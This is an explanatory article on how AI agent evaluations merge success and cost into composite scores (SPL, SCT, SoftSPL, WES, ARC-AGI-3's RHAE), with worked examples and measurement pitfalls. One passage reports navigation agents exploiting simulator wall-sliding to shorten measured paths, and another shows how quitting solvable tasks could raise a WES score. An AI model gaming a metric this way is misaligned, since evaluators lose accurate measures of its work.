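# Scoring AI agents on success and efficiency together: how composite scores work and where they mislead

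## What an agent evaluation measures, and why people merge the measurements

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in an environment to reach a goal, such as changing a flight booking, repairing a program or working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the term has no standard meaning. They compare definitions from two AI companies: OpenAI's stresses independence from the user, and Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own steps and tool use. The series of actions matters for measurement because two agents can reach the same goal, one in ten steps and the other in two hundred, and the longer route may cost many times as much. Evaluators therefore often record both whether the agent completed the task and how much it spent, and many merge the two into a single score.

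### The table behind a score

An evaluation gives an agent a set of tasks to attempt, each once or several times. One attempt by one agent at one task is a run, also called a trial, rollout or episode. The results form a table with a row for each task and a column for each run, and each cell records success or failure and a cost. These tables can be large. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models three runs each at 58 tasks in which a customer wants to order a car, for a total of 4,176 cells. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, or HAL (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), spent about $40,000 to collect 21,730 runs from nine models on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed rules for marking.

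Code, another model or a person judges whether a run succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes what an agent reports from the state in which it leaves the environment. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. The success rate is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. It can combine very different results, such as success in nine runs out of ten on one task and in half the runs on another.

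The cost entry is whatever a run uses up, which can be measured in several ways. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents across existing benchmarks, takes four measures from the log of every run: steps, input tokens, output tokens and elapsed time. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token.) Money is a fifth measure. These quantities do not rise in proportion to one another. An agent typically rereads the record of its earlier steps before each new one, and the record grows, so a late step tends to use more tokens than an early one. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) lists this growth and retries among the hidden costs of agents.

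What an efficiency score means can depend on what the evaluator counts. Han and colleagues counted tool calls (requests to other software, such as a route search) separately from messages to the customer, and asked people which of two successful runs was more efficient. In the score fitted to their choices, an extra message weighed about twice as much as an extra tool call. Where two runs differed only in tool calls, the score predicted people's choices no better than chance. That test used 80 judgements, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that the number of tool calls reflects little that a customer would mind. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which uses puzzle games without instructions, counts only the agent's moves in the game and leaves out the model's internal reasoning. An agent can therefore make few moves and still cost a lot of money to run.

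An agent evaluation always tests a model together with its harness, the software that feeds it observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory. A score is therefore incomplete if it is reported without the harness. (Many papers call the harness a "scaffold". Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the software that hands out tasks and records results.) Changing the harness can change the score greatly. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the foundation's Standard harness. The same model reached 99.9% with another harness, called Provider Adapter, according to an October 2026 report by the news site EconoTimes. In late July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had traced a threefold gain for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a setting that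 keeps the model's earlier reasoning and another that condenses a long record.

The recorded success rate and cost can also both be wrong. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed parts of HAL from its own logs. On a set of airline tasks, the software had graded only 51% of the runs made with one general-purpose harness, against 98% for a harness built for the benchmark, and had stored the ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded those runs by the benchmark's own rule, the general harness's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the 13-point gap between the two harnesses. The software also counted some model calls twice in just over half of the evaluations that had logs, so one entry shows $149.98 for work that cost $74.99. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings, but the old figures were still there in early November 2026.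 Neither error was apparent from the figures themselves, and no formula applied to them afterwards could have corrected it.

### From two entries to one number

A run of 20 actions means little until one knows how many the task needs. Evaluators therefore set a reference cost, the cost with which they compare the agent's. The efficiency ratio is the reference cost divided by the agent's cost:

efficiency ratio = reference cost ÷ agent's cost

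A ratio of 1 means that the agent spent as much as the reference, and 0.5 means that it spent twice as much.

Where the reference comes from affects how to read the ratio. In robot navigation, it is usually the shortest path to the goal, which no agent can beat, so a ratio of 1 is a perfect score. Han and colleagues had people play the part of the ride-ordering agent and used their median number of tool calls, which was between 3 and 22 depending on the task. An agent can beat the human median, so the designer of the score has to decide whether to give extra credit for that, and Han and colleagues give none. *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark in which models choose the settings of physics simulations, gets its reference from a brute-force search through possible settings.

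A composite score is one number computed from both success and cost. SimulCost has a simple one for each task:

E = S × (reference cost ÷ model's cost)

Here S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a failed task scores zero however few resources the model used. An aggregate summarises results over many tasks. The success rate is an aggregate but not a composite, since it ignores efficiency, while E for a single task is only a composite. Most headline scores are both, and the order of operations matters. SimulCost averages E over the solved tasks only, so failures count in its success rate but not in its efficiency figure. Including the failures as zeros could give a very different average from the same results.

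### The case for merging

Ranking agents by success alone is flawed because spending more on repeated attempts can raise the success rate. Model output varies by chance, so a second attempt at a failed task sometimes works. Where the environment supplies a check, such as test cases for a program, an agent can keep trying until the check passes. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites AlphaCode, a programming system whose success rate rose from near zero to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. The paper also reports an experiment on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A simple strategy of up to five retries, with a little more randomness each time, did about as well as the best of the elaborate agents then on record. One of those agents cost more than 50 times as much as the simple strategy.

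The models in that experiment are long out of date, and newer results are more mixed. *Claw-Eval* (2026) measured the share of tasks that a model solved in all three runs. With a larger reasoning budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 32.3% to 55.9% using 2.6 times the output tokens, while GPT-5.4's rose only from 57.8% to 60.2% using 2.3 times as many. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, agents that failed a task overwhelmingly failed it again on a plain retry because they repeated similar mistakes. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that on one security benchmark success rose with spending, but on another the best agent was not among the biggest spenders.

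Brute force does not always work, but there is still reason to count cost, because a reader who sees only a success rate cannot tell whether brute force worked in that case. The ranking of agents may also depend on the budget. In CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.5 trails its competitors when the spending cap is low, because its tokens are expensive, but it can rank first when the cap is high enough.

Ranking by cost alone is worse, because the cheapest agent is one that gives up at once. Kapoor and colleagues include this agent in HAL's charts, with zero success at zero cost, because anyone can get that result by not deploying an agent. Less extreme cases occur in practice. *CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests ways of trimming what an agent rereads, points out that a low total cost can reflect early failure and introduces two composite scores for that reason.

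An evaluator can publish success and cost side by side. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots one against the other, and HAL marks the Pareto frontier, the agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. But separate measures don't show whether an agent that solves more should rank above one that spends less. Evaluators need such a ranking to build a leaderboard, and researchers need one to tell whether their field is making progress. In 2018, a working group on robot navigation considered many of the methods in use incompatible and wanted a single summary measure for comparing agents. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) proposed SPL, success weighted by path length, which later designers of agent benchmarks have borrowed and adapted. The paper also encouraged researchers to report other measures alongside SPL.

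### Two agents and five tasks

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same five tasks once. Each task has a reference count of 10 actions and a limit of 50, and each action costs $0.10. This flat price is a simplification, because the record grows as an agent works.

| Task | Agent A | A's cost | Agent B | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved, 20 actions | $2.00 | solved, 10 actions | $1.00 |
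| 2 | solved, 20 actions | $2.00 | solved, 10 actions | $1.00 |
| 3 | solved, 20 actions | $2.00 | abandoned, 5 actions | $0.50 |
| 4 | solved, 20 actions | $2.00 | abandoned, 5 actions | $0.50 |
| 5 | failed, 50 actions | $5.00 | abandoned, 5 actions | $0.50 |
| All | 4 of 5 solved, 130 actions | $13.00 | 2 of 5 solved, 35 actions | $3.50 |

Agent A succeeds on 80% of tasks and spends $13.00, while agent B succeeds on 40% and spends $3.50. On the tasks it solves, A takes twice the reference number of actions, for an efficiency ratio of 0.5, and B takes exactly the reference number, for a ratio of 1. B saves money partly through skill, since it needs ten actions where A needs twenty, and partly by quitting early, but total cost doesn't show how much of the saving comes from each.

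Reasonable formulas rank the same two agents differently. One that gives most of its weight to success ranks A first, and one that divides total spending by the number of solved tasks ranks B first. Real results show the same split. With the model Qwen3.8-27B on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, the method of Li and colleagues solved 84.5% of the tasks, against 65.5% for an agent that rereads everything. On the composite that favours success, it scored 73.1 against 58.9. On their other composite, which averages model calls and tokens per solved task, its usage was 63% higher than the rereading agent's.

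### Three questions for one score

Much of this disagreement arises because people want different things from the number. They may want to know how capable an agent is, how efficiently it learns, or whether it is worth buying.

Capability is what an agent can do at all. A success rate under a generous limit comes close to measuring it, with resource use recorded mainly to guard against brute force. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers comparing models should leave out dollar costs, because prices fall over time and differ between sellers for reasons unrelated to the model. A looks better by this standard because it solved twice as many tasks. But B quit three tasks with 45 of its 50 actions unused, so its 40% success rate may reflect a readiness to quit more than an inability to continue.

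Learning is different from skill. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. Skill is the output of that process. An agent that has practised a game a million times may play it perfectly without learning anything as it plays. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, therefore counts an agent's actions in games it hasn't seen before and compares them with the actions of people who are also new to those games. The table does not record whether B had trained on its tasks, so we can't tell whether its ten actions are impressive evidence of learning or just a sign of a good memory.

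A buyer cares about the cost in dollars at today's prices, so the result of an evaluation can change even if the agent does not. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's model o3 fell by 80% after its release. They also found Claude Opus 4.1 on the Pareto frontier in three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens and in only one when they counted dollars, although the double counting that Liu found may have shifted both figures. A buyer also needs to know the consequences of a failure, which a plain success rate leaves out. A web benchmark typically gives the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card number. A firm with staff ready to take over may well prefer B, which spends fifty cents on a task it cannot do and then hands it back. A firm with nobody to take over would probably pay for A.

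## Success multiplied by path efficiency

SPL, the navigation score of Anderson and colleagues, fits on one line, but it rests on several choices, and later scores have changed most of them. (RHAE, the ARC-AGI-3 score, is one of its descendants.)

### Building SPL

A navigation agent starts somewhere in a building and has to reach a point, an object such as a refrigerator, or an area such as the kitchen. Some earlier studies ended the run as soon as the agent came close to the goal. Anderson and colleagues instead require the agent to signal that it has finished by taking a special action, DONE, because they wanted to know whether it had recognised the goal or merely stumbled on it. Success, written S, is 1 if the agent signals DONE within a set distance of the goal, by default twice the width of its body. Otherwise S is 0, even if the agent passed the goal but never signalled DONE.

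The efficiency ratio is ℓ ÷ p, where ℓ is the shortest path from start to goal, going around walls, and p is the path that the agent took. No path to the goal itself can be shorter than ℓ, but an agent can stop slightly short of the goal and still succeed, which would push the ratio above 1. The formula therefore divides by whichever of p and ℓ is larger, which caps the ratio at 1. Multiplying by S and averaging over all N runs gives:

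SPL = (1 ÷ N) × sum over runs of [S × ℓ ÷ max(p, ℓ)]

A failed run adds nothing to the sum but still counts in N. SPL therefore equals the success rate multiplied by the average efficiency ratio of the successful runs. An agent that takes the shortest path in half of its runs and fails the rest scores 0.5, the same as an agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary.

Agents A and B from the earlier example also tie on SPL if path length is measured in actions instead of metres, even though A solves twice as many tasks. A solves four of five tasks with a ratio of 0.5 on each, so its score is (4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.40. B solves two of the five with a ratio of 1 on each, so its score is (2 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0.40.

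The working group accepted some loss of this kind. Its model was computer vision, where agreement on tasks and evaluation had led to fast progress, and it wanted a primary measure that was simple enough to interpret. It suggested six others to report beside SPL:

- the success rate as a function of the distance travelled, relative to the shortest path
- the distance to the goal at the end of the run
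- SPL recalculated with stricter and looser definitions of success
- the distribution of the efficiency ratios
- the number of collisions and other infractions
- the time and energy spent

The distribution of efficiency ratios alone would be enough to tell A from B.

Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good SPL in a reasonably complex building that the agent had not seen before, and advised researchers to calibrate each dataset by measuring human performance. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) soon reported 0.95 in unfamiliar test buildings. Its agent had a depth camera and a sensor that gave its exact position, and was trained for 2.5 billion steps with SPL as part of its reward. An agent trained for just as long with only a colour camera and no position sensor reached 0.15. An SPL of 0.5 could therefore be poor or excellent, depending on what the agent can sense.

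### Known faults

In *ObjectNav Revisited*, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) listed faults in SPL that they thought experts understood but outsiders might not. One is high variance from run to run. The others would remain even with unlimited data.

An agent that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the success zone scores 0, the same as one that never moves. How much this matters depends on how often agents come close. *SatNav* (2026), a benchmark for drones, also reports "oracle success", which counts a run if the agent was near enough to the goal at any point. On familiar terrain, one agent, CMA, has a success rate of 9.5% and an oracle success rate of 44.9%, so it evidently reached the right place far more often than it stopped there. Its SPL of 9.3% doesn't reflect these near misses, and is close to the success rate because the few successful flights were almost perfectly direct.

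SPL counts only distance, so an agent could spin through a full circle before every move, to get a panoramic view, without lowering its score. Batra and colleagues see some merit in this approach, since it allows comparisons between robots with different sets of actions. The measured distance can also be wrong. Some simulators let an agent slide along a wall after hitting it. Agents learned to exploit this because distance was measured in a straight line between their recorded positions, and that line then cut through the wall. The organisers of the 2020 Habitat navigation challenge turned sliding off for that reason.

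Scores on short and long paths are not comparable. A two-metre detour reduces the ratio to 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 on a four-metre path but only to 20 ÷ 22 = 0.91 on a twenty-metre path. However, long paths can be harder to complete. Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent with only the position sensor. It coped with short paths, where it mostly had to turn towards the target and walk straight. On paths of 20 to 25 metres, its SPL was 0.3, compared with 0.95 for the agent with a depth camera. An average over a dataset therefore depends on the dataset's mix of path lengths. To account for this, *GuidedNav* (2026) splits its results into four groups by path length. Its method raises both success and SPL on the two longer groups and slightly lowers SPL on the two shorter ones.

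The reference path causes another problem when the agent has to search. *StopWatch* (2026) points out that the shortest path to an object is available only to an agent that already knows where the object is. It therefore also reports a version of SPL in which ℓ is the length of the path taken by an expert that explores the building. The paper's system comes first on both versions, but a given value means something different on each. In *F2A-ObjectNav* (Mirghasemi and Taheri, 2026), a person steered a simulated robot through three connected rooms in search of objects and succeeded every time, but still had an SPL of only 0.67.

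### Counting time, or partial progress

One repair replaces distance with time. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, compared a robot that has to stop in order to turn with one that can drive in curves. Curves make the path slightly longer but save time. Their score, SCT, has the same form as SPL:

SCT = S × T ÷ max(C, T)

C is the time the robot took, and T is the shortest possible time given its top speed and how it turns. On a real robot in an apartment, an agent that could drive in curves took 48 seconds on average, and one that could not took 74. On a scale of 0 to 100, the faster agent scored 89 on SPL and 57 on SCT, while the slower one scored 91 and 37. The test had only two routes with three trials each, so the two-point difference in SPL means little. But SPL did not reflect the faster agent's 26-second saving, as a measure of efficiency should.

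SCT takes more work to compute. A simulator usually comes with a map that gives the shortest path, but the fastest path depends on the robot, so the researchers had to write a search algorithm to estimate it. Different robots are also harder to compare by time than by distance. To keep the comparison possible, Yokoyama and colleagues used the curve-driving robot's T for both robots, so the other robot could not have scored 100 on most routes however well it drove.

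Another repair, SoftSPL, addresses the near miss by replacing S with progress towards the goal. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) gives the formula for one run as:

SoftSPL = (1 − final distance to goal ÷ initial distance to goal) × ℓ ÷ max(p, ℓ)

Suppose the goal is 10 metres away and an agent walks straight towards it but stops half a metre short, outside the success zone. SPL gives it 0 and SoftSPL gives it 0.95. An agent that stays where it is gets 0 on both, and one that ends farther away than it started gets a negative SoftSPL. The difference between the two scores matters most for agents that cannot tell exactly where they are. In *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020) removed the position sensor, so their agent had to estimate its own movements from what it saw. Its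 SPL was 0.51, whereas earlier agents with the sensor had been nearly perfect. Small errors in the estimate could leave such an agent close to the goal but outside the zone, and SPL alone does not show how much of the loss came from these near misses.

SoftSPL gives nearly full marks to an agent that drifts close to the goal but never recognises it, which the DONE action was meant to prevent. It also needs a distance to the goal at every point, and few tasks outside navigation have one. It is unclear, for example, how to measure the distance between a half-finished spreadsheet and a finished one. A variant for runs with several goals is easier to apply to other tasks. The survey *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation* (2025) calls it progress weighted by path length. It replaces S with the fraction of goals reached, and ℓ is the shortest path through all of them. Any task that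 divides into checkable parts could use the same formula, although someone has to decide what the parts are and whether to weight them equally.

### SPL in 2026

None of these variants has displaced SPL. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) calls SPL a key metric and lists it with eight others, including final distance to the goal and oracle success. Current papers usually report SPL next to the success rate. The two are more useful together than either is alone, because dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path efficiency of the successful runs.

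*Navigent* (2026), for example, reports 84.0% success and 72.9% SPL on R2R-CE, a benchmark in which agents follow written directions through simulated buildings. The agent's average efficiency on successful runs is 72.9 ÷ 84.0 = 0.87. The paper's reported margins over a rival, AgentVLN, imply that AgentVLN had 67.2% success and 64.7% SPL, for an efficiency of 0.96. Navigent leads by eight points of SPL because it arrives more often, even though its successful routes are less direct. Its extra arrivals may have been on harder routes, so the less direct paths don't prove that it navigates worse.

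Some papers add measures that cover failed runs or other costs. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026), which tests agents that explore a building to answer questions about it, also records how much closer each agent got to its target and how far it travelled. Mirghasemi and Taheri report time and the cost of calls to commercial models. In their three-room layout, the automatic configuration with the best SPL scored 0.54 and averaged 367 seconds per mission, while another scored 0.25 and averaged 281. Model calls cost the same for both. The times include failed missions, and each configuration had only 15 runs, but someone who wanted quick answers could not have picked the faster one from SPL.

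### WES: a penalty for slow failures

Designers of computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, face a similar problem. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) found an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job they think should take a person under 30 seconds. They built a reference list of steps for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that uses programs such as browsers and spreadsheets. Two graduate students worked out the fewest steps a typical user would need, checked each other's lists and then carried out the steps to make sure they worked. The average list ranges from 2.8 steps in GIMP, an image editor, to 13.2 in LibreOffice Calc, a spreadsheet program.

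The students also counted the steps a second way, grouping actions that a person could plan from a single look at the screen into one step. Clicking on a text field, typing and pressing Enter is three steps by the first count and one by the second. The average for LibreOffice Calc drops from 13.2 steps to 4.5.

The Weighted Efficiency Score, or WES, begins with an average that closely resembles SPL:

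WES⁺ = average over tasks of [S × human steps ÷ agent's steps]

There is no cap, so an agent that finds a shortcut can score more than 1 on a task. Like SPL, WES⁺ ignores the length of failed runs, which can be considerable. An agent called GTA1, trying to make Bing the default search engine, got stuck for 18 steps because it kept clicking in the wrong part of the window. That loop alone cost $8.47 and lasted 27 minutes. Abhyankar and colleagues therefore multiply by a penalty:

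WES = WES⁺ × (1 − average steps on failed tasks ÷ step limit)

The step limit is the maximum number of steps an agent can take. Agent A used all 50 steps on the one task it failed, so its multiplier is 1 − 50 ÷ 50 = 0, and its score is 0 despite its four successes. Agent B gave up after five steps each time, so its multiplier is 1 − 5 ÷ 50 = 0.9.

| | Agent A | Agent A with a limit of 100 | Agent B |
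|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| WES⁺ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average actions on failed tasks | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Step limit | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Multiplier | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| WES | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The middle column shows A's score if it is allowed 100 actions but still stops at 50 on the task it fails. A takes exactly the same actions, but its score rises from 0 to 0.20. Abhyankar and colleagues knew that limits differed between agents (theirs were 15, 50 or 100 steps) and considered it fairest to use each agent's own, since a higher limit allows an agent to take more steps. Using 100 for every agent would remove this anomaly, but an agent with a limit of 15 could then never have a multiplier below 0.85, however badly it used its steps.

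Another weakness of the multiplier is that it depends on the average length of failures, not their number. An agent that solves 99 out of 100 tasks and runs out of steps on the last one scores 0. An agent may even raise its score by giving up on a task it can solve. If A, with its limit of 50 actions, abandoned task 4 after one action, its WES⁺ would fall to 0.30, but its average failure would shrink from 50 actions to 25.5. The multiplier would then rise from 0 to 0.49, and WES from 0 to about 0.15.

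### What happened on OSWorld

Abhyankar and colleagues applied WES to published runs of 16 agents from 2024 and 2025, so the results are a better guide to the score than to what agents can do now. The best agent, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, succeeded on 41.4% of tasks and had a WES of 15.6%, or 9.6% when scored against the grouped human steps.

WES largely preserves the order of the agents by success rate, according to the paper. Of the 120 pairs that the 16 agents form, WES reverses 13 and ties two, but some of the reversals are large. Among agents with a limit of 50 steps, Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 succeeded on 34.5% of tasks and had a WES of 6.6%, while UI-TARS-72B-DPO succeeded on 23.7% and had a WES of 11.0%. A GPT-4o agent with a limit of 15 steps solved only 10.9% of tasks but had a WES of 8.5%, slightly higher than the 8.4% of InfantAgent, which solved 35.0%.

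The abstract also states that even the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. These figures are the success rate of Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 divided by its two WES values (41.4 ÷ 15.6 = 2.7 and 41.4 ÷ 9.6 = 4.3). The results section accurately describes them as reductions from the success rate. They don't measure how many extra steps agents take, because WES also penalizes failures. Agent B takes the reference number of actions on every task it solves, yet its success rate divided by its WES is 0.40 ÷ 0.36 = 1.1. With a limit of 100, Agent A's quotient is 4, although it takes only twice the reference number of actions on the tasks it solves.

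Estimating how many extra steps Agent S2 took therefore requires the multiplier, which the results table leaves out. If its failed runs used half the limit on average, a quotient of 2.7 would shrink to about 1.3 for the solved tasks. Even without a penalty, the average ratio doesn't give the number of extra steps. An agent that takes 10 steps on one ten-step task and 40 on another has ratios of 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625. Dividing one by that average gives 1.6, but the agent took 50 steps where 20 would have been enough, or 2.5 times as many.

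### Efficiency on solved tasks only

An evaluator who wants to measure extra steps can report efficiency separately, for solved tasks only. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, did this for six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. For each task an agent solved, they divided the agent's steps by a person's steps, then averaged these ratios, so lower is better. OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, while the other agents took about as many as a person. Operator also had the highest success rate, 61.3%, and four of the others were between 28% and 31%.

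Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to Operator's habit of exploring a website at length, where other agents commit to one approach and get stuck if it fails. That is plausible, but each agent's average covers only the tasks it solved, so the averages are based on different sets of tasks. Suppose that agent C does exactly what B does on tasks 1 and 2 and also solves task 3, taking 40 actions where the reference takes 10. B's average is 1 and C's is (1 + 1 + 4) ÷ 3 = 2, so C looks half as efficient although it solved one more task. SPL handles this case better, giving C 0.45 and B 0.40. Some of Operator's extra steps may likewise have gone into tasks that the other agents never solved. SimulCost's efficiency figure has the same weakness because it also leaves out failures.

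Leaving out failures also hides most of the waste. For Operator and two of the other agents, failed runs were nearly twice as long as successful ones.

Yokoyama and colleagues made the comparison fairer by recalculating the averages over only the runs that every agent had completed. In their simulations, the agent that stops to turn and the best of those that drive in curves had almost the same SPL over all runs (87.9 and 88.1), but their success rates were 94.0% and 98.8%. On the shared runs, SPL was 94.9 for the agent that stops and 91.6 for the other, so the near tie had hidden a real difference in path length, much as it does with A and B. The method worked well because all the agents were good, and the shared runs made up 87% of the total. With the six web agents, the shared set could contain at most 84 of the 300 tasks, the number the weakest agent solved, and most of them would probably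 be easy.

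## How ARC-AGI-3 scores action efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 adapts SPL to puzzle games that come without instructions. Players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, so a newcomer could take the shortest route only by luck. The benchmark therefore compares an agent's action count with the number of actions people needed the first time they played, rather than with the shortest route. The ARC Prize Foundation calls the score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray").

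The benchmark has 135 games: 25 public ones that anyone can play, 55 semi-private ones on which the foundation tests commercial models, and 55 fully private ones reserved for its annual competition. According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the private games are significantly harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them, so that developers can't prepare by studying the public set. Scores on different sets are therefore not comparable. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones.

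Each game has at least six levels, which the player must complete in order. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. At every turn, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and presses a key or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

### Computing the score for one game

The calculation starts with people. The foundation brought nearly 500 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and paid them a fixed fee for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, once each. For every level, the designers rank the people who completed it by their number of actions and take the median person's count as the human baseline. If the number of people is even, they take the less efficient of the two in the middle, so the baseline is third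 place among four people and also among five. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* then gives each completed level a score:

level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. An invented game with five levels shows how this works:

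| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Ratio | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.15 (4.00 without the cap) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | – | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 15 | 4.26 |

The game score is 4.26 ÷ 15 = 28.4%. A final rule limits it to the weighted share of levels that the agent completed, here (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15 = 66.7%. The limit doesn't change this score, but if the agent had earned 1.15 on each of the first four levels, the average would be 76.7% and the rule would reduce it to 66.7%. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

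Agents A and B tied at 0.40 on SPL, but they would not tie under ARC-AGI-3's scoring. If each of their five tasks were a single-level game, A would score 0.25 on each of its four successes and B would score 1 on each of its two. A would average 0.20 and B would average 0.40.

### The designers' reasons

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions rather than time, computing power or the risks that a player takes. The paper calls this an "opinionated decision". The designers chose actions because the same count works for people and machines, and because an agent that blindly tries every option uses a lot of them.

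ARC-AGI-3 scores each level separately because levels differ in length. In the public game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If actions were totaled across the whole game, five wasted actions on level 6 would add more to the total than all the actions needed to complete level 1. Separate scores also show where an agent starts to struggle.

Squaring the ratio penalizes inefficient play more heavily. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline would score 50% under a plain ratio, which the designers considered too generous, but scores 25% when the ratio is squared.

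Before the launch, the foundation saw a lot of inefficient play in a competition with a few trial games, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). The winner, StochasticGoose, mostly looked for actions that changed something on the screen, and completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions for a score of 12.58%. Scoring by efficiency already had odd effects. One agent completed 12 levels in 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%, slightly less than another that completed one level in 79 actions and then got no further. The framework published with the preview did not square efficiency or weight the levels. Both steps were added on 9 March 2026, shortly before the launch, according to the release notes in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit*.

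The cap on each level's score limits how much an agent can gain from a loophole. If people need 20 actions and an agent finds a trick that takes two, the ratio is 10 and its square is 100, which without the cap would outweigh every other level in the game. The maximum of 1.15 still gives a little credit for beating people.

Later levels count for more because they require a fuller understanding of the game, whereas random play sometimes solves the first level. In a six-level game, the first level is worth about 5% of the score (1/21) and the last about 29% (6/21). The limit based on completed levels prevents an agent from making up for unfinished later levels by completing early ones in very few actions.

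Averaging over games gives every game equal weight, just as the earlier ARC benchmarks gave every puzzle equal weight. A level therefore counts for less in a longer game. The public games have six to ten levels, and the last level of the longest game is worth 10 ÷ 55, or 18%, of that game's score.

### A discrepancy in the cap

Unlike the equation above, the one in the paper caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, so the maximum score for a level is 1.15² = 1.3225. This is probably a slip. The paper's own text gives the range of a level score as 0% to 115%, and the documentation also gives the maximum as 1.15. In its release notes for the scoring software, ARC Prize likewise describes a rise in the "per-level score cap" from 100% to 115%. Other passages mention a cap at "1.15x human baseline", which could describe either version.

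The order matters because fast levels can compensate for slow ones. Suppose an agent earns the maximum score on the first four levels of a five-level game. If that maximum is 1.15, the agent can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. If it is 1.3225, the agent can use about 68% more. The order makes no difference to an agent that never beats the baseline, so it hardly affected the models available at launch.

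### The revision of April 2026

The formula at launch was stricter. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it used the second-best person's action count as the baseline and capped each level's score at 100%. In April, after players and developers had submitted nearly a million scorecards for the public games, ARC Prize changed the formula to address two faults described in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

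When the baseline was the second-lowest action count among about ten people, luck could dominate the score on a level. In at least one game, players could not tell at the start which route was shortest, and one unlucky early choice could rule out the lowest possible count. The foundation therefore moved the baseline to the median. If five people complete a level in 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 actions, the baseline rises from 12 to 15, and the score of an agent that takes 15 actions rises from 64% to 100%.

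The other fault was that a player who comfortably beat the baseline on every level but one could still finish below 100%, because beating the baseline earned nothing extra. Raising the per-level cap to 115% fixed this. Suppose an agent in a six-level game uses 20% more actions than the baseline on level 3 and half as many as the baseline on every other level. It would have scored 95.6% under the old cap and now scores 100%.

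The foundation put the net effect of the two formula changes at half a percentage point, for both people and AI. Scores for the models tested at launch changed by less than that. Between The Decoder's list and the late April version of the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 0.37% to 0.4%, GPT-5.4 from 0.26% to 0.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.25% to 0.5%, and Grok 4.20 from 0% to 0.1%, which put Opus first instead of Gemini. Neither formula change can lower a score, so something else must also have changed for GPT-5.4's to fall, perhaps the settings or the runs themselves.

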